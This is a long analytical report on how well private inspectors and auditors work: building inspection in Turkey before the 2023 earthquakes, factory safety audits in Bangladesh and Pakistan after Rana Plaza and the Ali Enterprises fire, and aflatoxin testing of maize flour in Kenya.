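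*Yapı Denetim Mevzuatında Tespit Edilen Problemlerin Osmaniye İli Özelinde Değerlendirilmesi* (Boysal and Güvel, 2023) reports a survey of 267 people in the building trade in Osmaniye, a southern province that the 2023 earthquakes later hit. The respondents included 135 technical staff at 15 inspection firms. The paper was submitted in September 2022, well after the assignment of inspection firms had begun. Of the inspection staff, 54 per cent earned the minimum wage and 69 per cent said they received no technical training, yet 60 per cent considered the official fee rate adequate. These answers suggest that the fee may well be enough to pay for a proper inspection, but that setting the fee does not determine how much a firm spends on engineers.

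The penalties for poor work look uneven. For many failures the fine is between 10 and 30 per cent of the firm's fee for that building, and total fines are generally capped at half the fee. More serious failures, such as missing a departure from the approved structural plans, bring a one-year ban on new work. The ministry cancels a firm's licence after a third ban within ten years, or if the firm's neglect leads to irreparable structural damage within 15 years of the building coming into use. A ban or cancellation is a heavy loss for an inspection firm, but it can only happen if someone finds the fault.

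The ministry can examine inspection firms' work, but Law 4708 does not require it to repeat a set share of their checks unannounced. The assignment system tested in Gujarat included such repeat checks. Arslan recommends that public officials spend more time on building sites and inspect more effectively, which suggests that they are not there often enough. If nobody drills into the concrete to test it independently, defects may go unnoticed until an earthquake.

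Turkey has gone further with finished buildings. An article added in 2022 provides for a new inspection every five years of buildings that have passed through the system and received an identity certificate. The ministry's system assigns the firm, and the ministry pays it from its own 3 per cent share of the original inspection fees, so the occupants do not pay the firm. A firm that overlooks structural damage, or reports damage that does not exist, is barred from these inspections for a year. The penalty for false reports should discourage inspectors from failing every building to be safe.

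### What people in the trade say

Researchers have mostly evaluated the 2019 change by asking people who work under it. For a thesis, Arslan surveyed inspection firm partners, inspectors, contractors, site managers and officials in Konya. Arslan concluded that the changes made an important contribution to the quality of inspections and buildings, but that practical problems remained and the law had not fully achieved its purpose.

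Electronic monitoring of concrete samples and a classification system for contractors arrived in the same period as assignment, and the thesis credits all three. If buildings did get better, any of the three could be responsible. Some respondents also had a stake in the answer, since a queue guarantees work to inspection firms that might not have won it in an open market.

*Yapı Denetim Firmaları İçin Uygulanan Havuz Sisteminin Osmaniye İli Özelinde Değerlendirilmesi* (Boysal, Güvel and Budak, 2026) has the most promising design of these studies because it combines a survey in Osmaniye with a comparison of how jobs were spread among inspection firms before and after 2019. It reports that assignment made the distribution fairer and ended the firms' dependence on contractors and owners. However, assigning jobs by queue would make the distribution fairer even if inspectors never visited a site.

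Their summary is hard to interpret on quality. It states that construction quality in 2011 and 2019 "did not affect the improvement in the system", and then that the 2019 change had more effect on construction quality than the 2011 one. On the most favourable reading, the 2019 reform did more for quality than the introduction of inspection itself, but the summary does not show how much either achieved. The earlier Osmaniye survey is clearer but addresses a different question. About 82 per cent of its respondents agreed that inspection had raised building quality after it reached the province in 2011. Its conclusions also praise assignment, although none of the survey questions it tabulates asked about that.

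İnce and Soylu interviewed staff at four inspection firms in Antalya and Burdur, two provinces in the south-west, and their findings are less favourable. Some firms do not inspect every project thoroughly, and some leave defects out of their reports. Contractors still form close relationships with inspection firms, which the 2019 system was meant to reduce. Four firms are a small sample, and İnce and Soylu do not report how many people described each problem. Still, inspectors have little reason to invent faults in their own trade, so these complaints deserve more weight than the positive comments.

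None of this evidence measures the strength of the concrete. A better study would compare the crushing strength of concrete cores from finished buildings whose owners chose the inspector with that of cores from buildings whose inspector was assigned through the queue. The floor-area limit makes this comparison possible because buildings just below and just above it should be similar in most other ways. The comparison would be less reliable if owners designed their buildings to stay under the limit, but that would also be worth knowing.

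### Old and new buildings in 2023

The earthquakes of 6 February 2023, of magnitudes 7.7 and 7.6, killed more than 50,000 people. By 14 February the ministry had counted 9,146 collapsed buildings in ten provinces. It classed 9,014 as built before 1999 and only 132, or 1.4 per cent, as newer. The president's communications office published the count in a bulletin intended to counter disinformation. It was a very early count, as İnce and Soylu point out, and the newer buildings' share later grew. At a conference in Istanbul that September, officials said that more than 90 per cent of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999, leaving up to about 10 per cent that were newer.

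Both figures sound like good news for inspection, but neither is a collapse rate. To get one, it is necessary to know how many buildings of each age were standing on the morning of the earthquakes. If newer buildings were a share *n* of all buildings and a share *s* of the collapsed ones, then

newer buildings' collapse rate ÷ older buildings' collapse rate = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*n* ÷ (1 − *n*)]

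The answer depends heavily on *n*, and the values of *n* in this table are invented. A result of 1 means that newer and older buildings collapsed equally often.

| Newer buildings as a share of all buildings (*n*) | Ratio if they were 1.4% of collapses | Ratio if they were 10% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With the later figure of 10 per cent, newer buildings could have been anywhere from twice to one-ninth as likely to collapse as older ones, depending on their share of all buildings. Turkey has built so much since 1999 that surely more than a tenth of its buildings are newer, so newer buildings probably collapsed less often. The published shares are not enough to work out how much less often, and a serious comparison would also have to allow for building height, soil and the strength of shaking at each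 site.

Even a large difference between older and newer buildings would not show that inspectors caused it. İnce and Soylu write that the older concrete buildings went up before ready-mixed concrete was common, when builders used smooth steel bars for reinforcement. Newer buildings generally have ready-mixed concrete and ribbed bars, which grip the concrete better, so they would probably have stood up better than the older ones even without inspectors.

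The newer buildings were not necessarily inspected, either. Only three of the ten provinces in the ministry's count, Adana, Gaziantep and Hatay, were among the 19 pilots. Law 4708 did not apply in the other seven until 2011. Those seven had 64 of the 132 newer buildings that collapsed, and some of the 64 may have been built in the decade before 2011 without a licensed inspector.

The figures are almost useless as evidence on the 2019 reform. They combine everything built over more than two decades, and assignment had existed for only the last four years. Projects with earlier inspection contracts kept them, and many of the buildings that the queue did cover would still have been under construction in February 2023. Even a separate count of the latest buildings would mix the effect of assignment with the effect of the stricter design rules in the 2018 earthquake code.

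### Rönesans Residence

The collapse of Rönesans Residence in Hatay shows more clearly how the older system could fail to stop unsafe construction. The 15-storey complex had four blocks and 249 units, and was built between 2011 and 2013 with a licensed firm inspecting the work. More than 200 people died when it collapsed in the earthquakes.

Inexperience with the system is a weak excuse here, because Hatay had been a pilot province and the law was about ten years old when work on the complex began. Its owner would have been free to choose the inspector. That fits the suspicion that inspectors went easy on the people who hired them, but a single collapse cannot prove it, since a faulty design, an unsuitable site or an honest mistake can also bring a building down. İnce and Soylu count inspection failures as one of several causes of such collapses.

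### Amnesties and officials

An inspector who reports a violation depends on the municipality to act on it. Boysal and Güvel asked 16 technical staff at municipalities in Osmaniye whether they reported those responsible to the ministry's provincial office when they found a building that broke the terms of its permit. Thirteen said no. This is a tiny sample from one province, but officials seem to have little reason to falsely admit to neglecting a duty.

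The state has also granted an amnesty for building violations. Added to the zoning law as a temporary article, it covered buildings put up before 31 December 2017 without a permit or in breach of one, and it let owners register them and receive a certificate. The official aims were to prepare for disasters and to make "zoning peace" with the owners. The first aim has some merit, since a government can hardly strengthen buildings it does not know exist. But about 72 per cent of the people in the Osmaniye survey thought the amnesty had not been useful, as did 69 per cent of the contractors surveyed, who might have been expected to welcome it.

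An amnesty can weaken inspection long after it closes. A builder who expects another one has less to fear from an honest report, because the violation can be made legal later, and an inspector who expects one may see little point in writing the report. İnce and Soylu list repeated amnesties, illegal construction and poor inspection among the reasons Turkey's earthquakes have been so deadly. Boysal and Güvel propose a deadline for owners to turn their registration certificates into ordinary occupancy permits. Buildings that missed it would become illegal again.

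Law 4708 also does not threaten everyone involved with prison. It provides for sentences of six months to three years for inspection firms' partners and engineers who seriously abuse their duties, and for contractors, site managers, designers and laboratory staff. An inspector who certifies a check that never took place can be prosecuted for forging an official document. The article that sets these penalties does not mention the municipal officials who issue the permits and receive the inspectors' reports, so prosecutors would have to use other laws against an official who ignored a report about a dangerous building.

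## Garment factory safety in Bangladesh and Pakistan

Turkey licenses its building inspectors and its courts can jail them, but the private auditors who mattered most to garment exporters in Bangladesh and Pakistan worked to codes written abroad. Foreign clothing brands wanted the audits, largely to protect their reputations, and could punish a bad factory by taking their orders elsewhere. Two disasters within eight months, one in Bangladesh and one in Pakistan, discredited those audits. Brands and trade unions then set up a much stricter system in Bangladesh and later extended it to Pakistan.

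### A certificate three weeks old

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that covers fire safety. Social Accountability International, the non-profit behind the standard, confirmed the issuer and date in its *Q & A* (2012).

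Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) points out that both clearly violated SA8000. A federal investigation found that an illegally built wooden mezzanine had burned quickly and blocked the stairs, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour groups.

RINA (2018) says that it audited the factory in two stages, that the factory complied at the time, and that conditions had changed before the fire about two months later. This is possible, since a manager can lock a door quickly. But Abdulrauf Shaikh, a veteran inspector, visited for a European clothing company in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, and found a locked fire exit each time. His last visit was at about the time RINA says the factory complied. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* reports that when he confronted the owners,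 they told him they were SA8000-certified and his verdict was his own affair.

RINA has not released its audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare it with Shaikh's account. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the victims' representatives allege that neither RINA nor its Pakistani subcontractor visited the factory. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, the certificate was closer to a forgery than to a lenient report. It is also unclear who paid for the audit, though Short and colleagues note that factories seeking an SA8000 certificate sometimes arranged and paid for the audit themselves.

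One buyer said in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that an independent firm had also audited the factory four times, the last in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left".

In 2020, a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison, while the owners went free (Clean Clothes Campaign, *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*). An open fire exit would have saved lives however the fire started, even though no auditor could have predicted arson.

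The families also complained to Italy's national contact point, a government office that hears complaints about multinational companies under OECD guidelines. The office proposed that RINA pay US$400,000 to those affected, but RINA refused to sign the agreement, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The office could then only recommend a "humanitarian gesture" that implied no liability (Italy National Contact Point, 2020).

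### The audit that left out the building

Rana Plaza, near the Bangladeshi capital Dhaka, was built in 2006 on a former pond without proper approvals. It was meant for shops and offices, and its frame was too weak for industrial machinery. The owner later added two floors and was finishing another, the ninth, when cracks appeared in the columns on 23 April 2013. Government officials ordered everyone out. The owner announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers told their workers to return. The next morning the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people.

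*Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) uses the record of a Canadian lawsuit to describe what auditors had done at Rana Plaza. New Wave, the largest employer in the building, had over 1,600 garment workers. About half of its work came from Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, which hired the testing company Bureau Veritas in 2011 to audit its suppliers. Loblaw chose a "basic social audit", which covered matters such as wages, working hours, and health and safety. It cost US$1,200, and the factory paid. Bureau Veritas would also have checked the building's structure for another US$2,000, a little over a dollar for each New Wave worker.

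Even with a basic audit, Bureau Veritas reported 21 violations in 2011 and nine more in 2012. Its auditors noted both times that the factory licence was missing, which they classed at their second-highest level of risk, and the 2011 report included photographs of the illegal floors. The auditors gave their client, Loblaw, reasons to worry rather than a false pass, but neither company followed up and Loblaw kept ordering clothes. Loblaw changed auditors in January 2013, and the new firm was due to make its first visit to New Wave on the day of the collapse.

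In June 2012 the Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, audited Phantom Apparel, another factory in the building, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a European retailers' scheme. The audit did not cover structure, but its report described the building's construction quality as good, according to *More for show than safety* by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin legal group that brought a complaint against the company. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) responds that social auditors have no expertise in structural analysis, and that Germany's contact point found no direct link between the audit and the collapse. Both points may be right, but the auditors should not have praised construction they were not qualified to assess.

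Courts in Ontario accepted the same defence. In 2017, a judge dismissed the victims' lawsuit against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the two companies over C$2.3 million in costs. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports that the appeal court held that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty to check the building's structure because it had never undertaken to do so. The ruling is legally unsurprising, but it gives auditors a bad incentive to reduce their liability by agreeing to check less. A narrower audit also saves the buyer money, and workers have no say in what it covers.

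### What nearly 17,000 audits show

Disasters are a poor guide to ordinary audits, so Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one large auditing company that asked not to be named. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries, and most were of factories that made garments, accessories, electronics or toys. The researchers counted the violations in each report, such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked exits. Their model compared audits of the same factory with one another, so a factory that was always dangerous could not distort the results.

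The average audit listed 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number varied with who did the audit and who paid the auditors, after allowing for the other factors.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported per audit |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
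| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

Training in auditing skills helped, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Experience also helped, but less with each year. On the paper's rounded estimates, the number of violations found stops rising once the longest-serving auditor has been with the company about nine years. The researchers suggest that female auditors may search more thoroughly or follow the rules more strictly, and that female workers may talk more openly to them. The researchers could not test these explanations.

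Nobody repeated these audits, so the study measures how many violations auditors reported, not how many existed. A stricter team may be more accurate, or it may just record more trivial faults. Auditors also reported fewer violations with each visit. A factory's fourth audit listed 2.8 fewer than its first, which could mean that the factory had improved or that its managers had learned what auditors look for.

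In the supply-chain data, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a smaller effect than Gujarat's experience might suggest. The two studies measured different things, but the auditing arrangements also differed. Gujarat's plants had chosen their own auditors, whereas in the supply-chain data the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. An auditor paid by the factory therefore still had reason to please the brand, which may have limited the effect of payment.

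Short and Toffel later reviewed research on private monitors in several fields, including company accounts. They found that monitors are more lenient when the firm they check pays them directly, when they have known it for a long time or hope to sell it other services, and when they face more competitors or have less training, according to Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*. In the TÜV Rheinland case, the German contact point recommended that the industry discuss whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018).

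Better auditors would not have prevented the Rana Plaza collapse, though, if their checklist left out the building's structure. In the company's data, the health and safety part of an audit had no heading for the building's structure. Its 28 items covered emergency preparedness (seven), fire safety (five), the work floor (eight) and toilets (eight).

### Why it took Rana Plaza

Unions had been asking for structural checks for years. In 2005 a sweater factory near Dhaka collapsed and killed 65 workers. A trade union body then reported that about 90 per cent of Bangladesh's garment factories were at risk of collapse or ill-equipped for the work. In 2010 unions and campaign groups asked brands to press for a review of every multi-storey factory and to publish the results of all safety inspections.

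According to Doorey, by September 2012 only two companies, the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, had signed the unions' safety agreement, which needed at least four more major buyers to take effect. That November a fire at the Tazreen factory in Dhaka killed 112 workers, but no other buyer joined. After Rana Plaza collapsed, the unions and campaign groups issued a revised text on 5 May 2013, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and Loblaw was among the companies that signed that month.

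So the brands could have done this earlier. The publicity was what changed, which fits another finding by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) from the same kind of data. Working conditions improved more where suppliers ran a greater risk of exposure and where their buyers were more sensitive to it. They improved most where auditors were also well trained and the monitoring was cooperative.

### How the Accord works

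The Accord is a contract between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Brands had previously used codes of conduct, promises that each company made on its own terms and could quietly neglect. Under the Accord, the brands owe duties to the unions, whose members work in the factories. Brands and unions had equal votes on the committee that ran the Accord, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

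The brands also pay for the inspections, each according to how much it buys from Bangladesh. This makes the Accord a kind of central pool, so no single brand can cut the fee or drop structural checks to save US$2,000. The Accord hired its own engineers, who inspected the structure, fire safety and electrical wiring of well over a thousand factories.

The engineers' reports are public, and each comes with a repair plan and deadlines, so workers, unions and rival buyers can see which hazards remain. Ordinary social audits, however, belong to whoever commissioned them. RINA still keeps its Ali Enterprises report private, and one complaint about the TÜV Rheinland audit was a demand to see the contract and the report.

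Many factory owners say they cannot afford repairs, so the Accord requires brands to make sure their suppliers can pay for them, whether through loans, direct payment or better commercial terms. Workers also have the right to refuse unsafe work, and to be paid for a limited time if a factory closes for repairs.

A factory that refuses to make repairs, after warnings, loses the business of every brand in the Accord. This threat is serious because the brands act together. In an invented example, a factory earns US$500,000 a year in profit and needs US$300,000 of repairs. If a single brand that buys a tenth of its output leaves, the factory loses only US$50,000 a year, and its losses take six years to match the cost of the repairs. If the Accord's brands together buy 80 per cent, the factory loses US$400,000 a year by refusing, and its losses match the cost of the repairs in nine months. The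 threat is weakest for a factory with plenty of other customers. If brands outside the Accord take up half of the lost orders, the nine months become 18.

If the unions believe that a brand has broken the contract, they can take it to an arbitration panel, whose decision courts in the brand's own country can enforce. The unions did this to two brands in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements. The workers who sued Loblaw had no contract with the company, so they had to argue that it owed them a duty of care, and they lost before trial.

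### A boiler nobody checked

In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a Bangladeshi factory that both the Accord's engineers and TÜV Rheinland had visited. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* reports that TÜV Rheinland's social audit seemingly ignored many of the factory's problems and never mentioned hazards that the Accord had already published, which the auditors could have found with an internet search. The campaign helped design the Accord and is not neutral about the Accord's rivals, but anyone could compare the two sets of findings.

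The Accord also fell short at Multifabs, because its programme did not cover boilers, much as Loblaw's audits had not covered structural safety. The Accord responded by starting a pilot of boiler checks. Every audit leaves something out, but here the inspectors took responsibility for fixing the gap instead of using it as a legal defence.

### Owners, government and the handover

Factory owners in Bangladesh resented the Accord. They complained that foreign brands imposed expensive repairs and then bargained over shirt prices as hard as before. Some of this was self-interest, since owners who had escaped inspection for years would not welcome it. But the Accord required brands to help pay for repairs, and owners who had to chase several buyers for contributions had a real grievance.

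The government objected that a body answering to foreign companies and unions was deciding which Bangladeshi factories could work for much of the export market. Officials wanted national agencies to take over, and a High Court case in Dhaka threatened to close the Accord's office. In 2020 the Accord handed its local inspections to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions.

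This gave the inspections more legitimacy in Bangladesh, but it also gave the audited parties a say over their auditor, which is a common way for auditors to be captured. The brands' duties remain in a separate contract, the International Accord, so owners on the council cannot vote them away. Factories still need pressure to make repairs. At a 2025 meeting of the Accord's members, the council's team proposed giving factories clearer instructions after inspections and holding meetings about unresolved faults sooner, according to the International Accord's *Recap*.

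### Pakistan, eleven years later

Pakistan's factory fire happened before the Rana Plaza collapse in Bangladesh, but the Accord did not expand to Pakistan until 2023. By mid-2025, the Pakistan Accord's brands were buying from over 645 suppliers, which employed over 655,000 workers, according to the trade publication Just Style. Engineers had inspected more than 245 factories for fire, electrical and structural safety. They began inspecting boilers in February 2025 and had inspected 51 by the summer.

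Workers can also complain directly to the Accord. Just Style reported that it had received 85 complaints by June 2025, 58 of them about health and safety, including injuries, heat and drinking water. Complaints can reveal problems that arise between inspections, because workers are the first to know if a door is locked the day after the engineer leaves.

Inspections have moved faster than repairs. The International Accord told suppliers in August 2026 that it had completed preliminary cost estimates for repairs at over 80 factories, so many owners and brands were still working out what the repairs would cost. It had also published an initial batch of reports, covering 30 factories. In *14 Years Since the Baldia Factory Fire*, the Accord warned factories not to hire anyone who claimed to represent it.

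The Pakistan Accord looks secure for now. In February, IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported that the renewed agreement had taken effect on 1 January and that more than 100 brands had signed again. According to Just Style, it runs to the end of 2026 and then renews automatically until the end of 2029. International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Advisory Board Reaffirms Strong Support for Workplace Safety* (2026) reports that a board of Pakistani suppliers backed the programme on 2 December, arguing that it made the country more competitive. Suppliers have an obvious reason to please their customers, but Bangladesh's factory owners had the same reason and still complained.

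The International Accord had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most so far (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). Not all of them buy from Pakistan, so the smaller number of brands there, about 100, does not necessarily reflect reluctance.

### Workers whom buyers cannot protect

Foreign buyers do much of what a state inspectorate would do for exporting factories. They pay engineers, publish faults and punish refusal, and they can do this because factories want their orders. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* quotes the view that "There is no greater power than a purchase order."

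A factory that sews for the home market, or only for brands outside the Accord, has no such order to lose. Export factories can also pass work to smaller workshops, and according to the same article, social audits generally exclude subcontractors. New Wave was a subcontractor. Loblaw knew about it, approved it and supplied half its work, which Doorey calls unusual for a Canadian company. Most buyers know less about their suppliers' subcontractors and have less influence over them.

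Many workers are missing from the state's records too. Ali Enterprises employed thousands of people, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, but had registered only 268 with the provincial social security institution. A brand can insist on contracts in the factories it buys from, but it can't register workers or enforce building law in other factories.

The brands' strongest sanction cannot clear a dangerous building, because it depends on warnings and cancelled orders and takes months to work. The Bangladeshi state got the most important decision right on 23 April 2013, when its officials ordered people out of Rana Plaza. The owner and the factory managers overruled them the same day, and nobody with the power to keep the building closed was there to stop them.

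## Food testing and certification in Africa and India

Clothing brands could cut an unsafe factory out of the export trade, but no foreign buyer has that power over the mills that supply Kenyans with maize flour. The flour's worst hazard is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on maize in the field and in storage. Aflatoxin can contaminate flour without changing its taste, smell or look, so mills have to test for it. By 2014 some Kenyan mills were doing so, but many could not trust their results.

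### Honest tests with wrong answers

Aflatoxin can kill in large doses, and smaller doses over many years cause liver cancer and may stunt children's growth. *Demand for Aflatoxin-Safe Maize in Kenya* (Hoffmann, Moser and Herrman, 2018) reports that a 2004 outbreak sickened at least 317 Kenyans and killed 125. Kenya's legal limit is 10 parts per billion (ppb), half the limit in the United States, because Kenyans eat so much maize.

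The Kenya Bureau of Standards (Kebs) took samples at mills and shops but rarely punished anyone. None of three millers researchers interviewed in 2013 had ever received a citation. Of 94 packets the researchers had tested from one of those mills, 27 per cent were over the limit, compared with 26 per cent across branded flours that year.

A rapid test cost about US$11 to 16 per truckload. In 2014, staff of Texas A&M AgriLife Research, an American agricultural research agency, asked milling companies to test a sample whose aflatoxin content the staff already knew. According to APTECA's *Proficiency Testing*, only 20 per cent of the first participants were satisfied with their laboratory's result. This is a loose measure because it doesn't show how large the errors were. But millers have little reason to criticise their own laboratories, so the errors were probably serious.

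Back-checks like those used in Gujarat do little to improve accuracy when a laboratory's staff believe their wrong readings. The staff don't expect a back-check to contradict them, and a fine would not show them which step of the test they are getting wrong.

### How APTECA works

AgriLife's remedy was a programme called Aflatoxin Proficiency Testing and Control in Africa (APTECA). It copied a scheme in Texas, where aflatoxin also contaminates maize. A Texan grain elevator (a business that stores and trades grain) tests a load once by an approved method, and the buyer, the crop insurer and the regulator all rely on that result (Fannin, 2017, *Review of aflatoxin co-regulation model focus of week-long demonstration*).

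In Kenya the mills still did their own testing, and APTECA audited it. APTECA first trained the mills' analysts and required them to qualify. Hoffmann, Muiruri and colleagues (2019), in *Aflatoxin Proficiency Testing and Control in Kenya*, report that 31 analysts at 15 mills qualified in 2015 by measuring seven samples containing 3.1 to 28 ppb of aflatoxin.

APTECA also supplied maize with a known aflatoxin content as reference material. Analysts test it every week. If the reading is wrong, they know that the kit or the method is at fault before they approve any flour.

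A proficiency test does the same for a whole group of laboratories. The organiser sends each one the same material, keeps the true value back, and scores the answers:

*z* = (laboratory's reading − known value) ÷ standard deviation that the organiser allows

If the known value is 20 ppb, the organiser allows a standard deviation of 4 and a laboratory reports 34, *z* is 3.5. By convention, a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. AgriLife ran five rounds in 2014 and 2015 with samples of 5 to 40 ppb. No laboratory scored above 3 until the last round, when five of the 16 taking part did. The sample in that round contained 5 ppb, half the legal limit.

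Each mill also had to write a food safety plan that set out how to sample every incoming truck and required a test of each finished batch before packing. Auditors reviewed the test records weekly, and AgriLife's laboratory in Nairobi, accredited by the Kenya Accreditation Service, checked the mills' results. A mill that met all these conditions could label its flour "Aflatoxin tested - process verified by APTECA". A mill whose flour repeatedly exceeded the limit had to correct the problem and temporarily lost the label.

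The label certifies a mill's process, but even a mill with excellent analysts will sell some flour over the legal limit. When the 31 analysts qualified, their readings of the same sample had an average standard deviation of 19.2 per cent. If readings scatter evenly around the true value by that much, a batch that contains 12 ppb will pass about one time in five, and a batch at 15 ppb about one time in 25. A legal batch at 8 ppb will fail about one time in ten. Sampling adds more error, because one corner of a truckload can be far more contaminated than the rest.

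### What the programme's staff claimed

APTECA's *Facilitating ISO Accreditation* gives the testing accuracy of participating firms as 95 per cent after they joined, but does not define accuracy. Timothy Herrman, the Texas state chemist, whose office developed the approach, told Fannin that about 20 per cent of Texan grain elevators tested accurately before the scheme there and more than 95 per cent did afterwards. Kenya may have produced nearly the same pair of numbers, or somebody may have carried them over from Texas. Either way, the share of millers who were satisfied in 2014 cannot serve as a baseline for the later accuracy figure, because the two measure different things.

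The journal paper by Hoffmann and colleagues is better evidence. They compared the mills' results before and after the mills' analysts adopted the programme's methods and found that accuracy had improved, though the abstract gives no figure. Herrman co-wrote the paper, and the laboratory that verified the mills' testing belonged to AgriLife, so the check was independent of the mills but not of the programme.

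The same abstract credits the programme with safer food for about 10 million Kenyans. That number probably comes from the millers' trade association. When the label appeared in 2015, Food Security Portal's *Eliminating Aflatoxins in Maize Flour* estimated that members of the Kenya Cereal Millers Association together reached 10 million customers, and said the association was encouraging its members to join APTECA. Only 13 Kenyan firms had subscribed to the verification programme by December 2018.

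CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, went further in *Maize millers in Kenya adopt a quality control approach* (2019), writing that maize products entering Kenyan markets as a result did not exceed the legal limit. That November, Kebs banned five flour brands for too much aflatoxin. Two of the companies, Kenblest and Alpha Grain, seem to be on the list in APTECA's *Industry, Government & Laboratory Participants*. A company could be on that list without holding the label, so the bans do not prove that labelled flour was unsafe. But CGIAR's claim was about the millers' products in general, and it was too strong. Kebs banned 17 brands in January 2020, according to *Gov't Bans the Sale of 17 Maize Flour Brands* (Wanjohi, 2020).

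One of the five companies banned in 2019 replied that independent tests had found only 1.5 ppb in its flour. The millers' association complained that results vary between laboratories, according to Nation's *Millers question Kebs' standards over ban on 5 maize flour brands* (2019). A proficiency test, in which both laboratories measure a sample with a known value, could have settled part of this dispute. The rest might have remained, because contamination can differ between batches. Kebs is also on APTECA's list of participants.

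### What was in the flour

The best measurement of aflatoxin in Kenyan maize flour comes from a 2021 survey. For *Aflatoxin contamination of maize flour in Kenya*, Hoffmann, Ndisio and colleagues (2025) bought flour in ten urban areas every two months and tested 1,255 samples in a laboratory. Ten per cent of the branded packets exceeded the aflatoxin limit. The rate was 2 per cent for the six brands with national distribution and 13 per cent for regional brands. At the small local mills where many Kenyans have their maize ground, about one sample in four exceeded the limit.

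The share of branded flour that was illegal fell from 26 per cent in 2013 to 10 per cent in 2021. The improvement was probably real. The two studies sampled different places in different weather, but the later one deliberately used each firm's cheapest brand, which tends to be the most contaminated. It is much harder to credit the improvement to APTECA, because the 2021 survey did not separate members' brands from others. The surveyors recorded the brand of every packet, though, so somebody could match their results against the programme's membership.

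Sifting may also explain why branded flour is safer than flour from small mills. Aflatoxin collects in the germ and bran of the kernel, and big mills sift most of these out. In the survey's last two rounds, the laboratory also graded the small mills' flour by how refined it was. Their finer flour averaged 3.3 ppb of aflatoxin and branded flour 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Small mills were not part of APTECA, so sifting alone may account for most of the gap between branded flour and theirs.

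Kebs's own figures cover a longer period. Kajilwa (2024), in *Kebs targets grain millers as aflatoxin compliance levels decline*, reports the share of millers' flour that met the limit:

| Month | Compliance with the aflatoxin limit |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 63.0% |
| October 2021 | 91.8% |
| May 2023 | 70.0% |
| August 2023 | 73.8% |
| May 2024 | 62.2% |

Kebs presented this as a collapse after 2021, but part of the decline is seasonal. In the survey by Hoffmann and colleagues, contamination peaked in June and dropped from October, when fresh maize arrived from the Rift Valley, where the risk is lower. The one excellent figure in the table comes from October, so the two figures for May are a fairer comparison. They still show a fall of nearly eight points in a year.

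Geoffrey Muriira, Kebs's director of quality assurance, blamed a softer approach. Kebs had stopped naming offending brands in public notices and tried to deal with millers privately, which he said was not working. Drought had also forced Kenya to import grain between 2020 and 2022. Ken Nyagah, who chairs a millers' group, told the same meeting that some mills had shrunk or closed because they could not find clean maize. Accurate testing does little to help a mill in that position, because an owner who learns that the only maize on offer is illegal must still choose between rejecting it and staying in business.

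Aflatoxin is still a problem in Kenyan grain. At an event for World Food Safety Day in June 2026, Kenya's agricultural research organisation reported grain on sale with up to 500 ppb of aflatoxin, 50 times the limit, according to Milling MEA's *KALRO, KEBS raise alarm over dangerous aflatoxin levels in Kenyan grains*. That figure is a maximum, and it applies to loose grain, which a scheme for large mills does not cover.

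### Who would pay for the label

APTECA's founders hoped that shoppers would prefer tested flour. Osho Grain Millers was the first to use its label, on the cheap Tupike brand, in June 2015. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly assigned 73 shops to different levels of promotion. Some had posters and leaflets about aflatoxin, some also had a discount of about 10 per cent, and 24 had neither.

Tupike sales rose by 22 per cent in the first week of leafleting. The effect faded as soon as the leafleting stopped, and by the third round the leaflets had no measurable effect. Discounts worked better, keeping sales about 50 per cent higher for the three weeks after each one, but seven weeks after the last round this gain had also disappeared. Shoppers still remembered the brand months later but had gone back to buying as before.

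Research money had paid Osho's extra costs, and AgriLife had waived the membership fee. Without those subsidies, a mill would have to pay for weekly audits and constant testing, and the label sells little extra flour. The mill's other reasons to join are fear of a public ban, which depends on Kebs, and fear that a journalist will test its flour.

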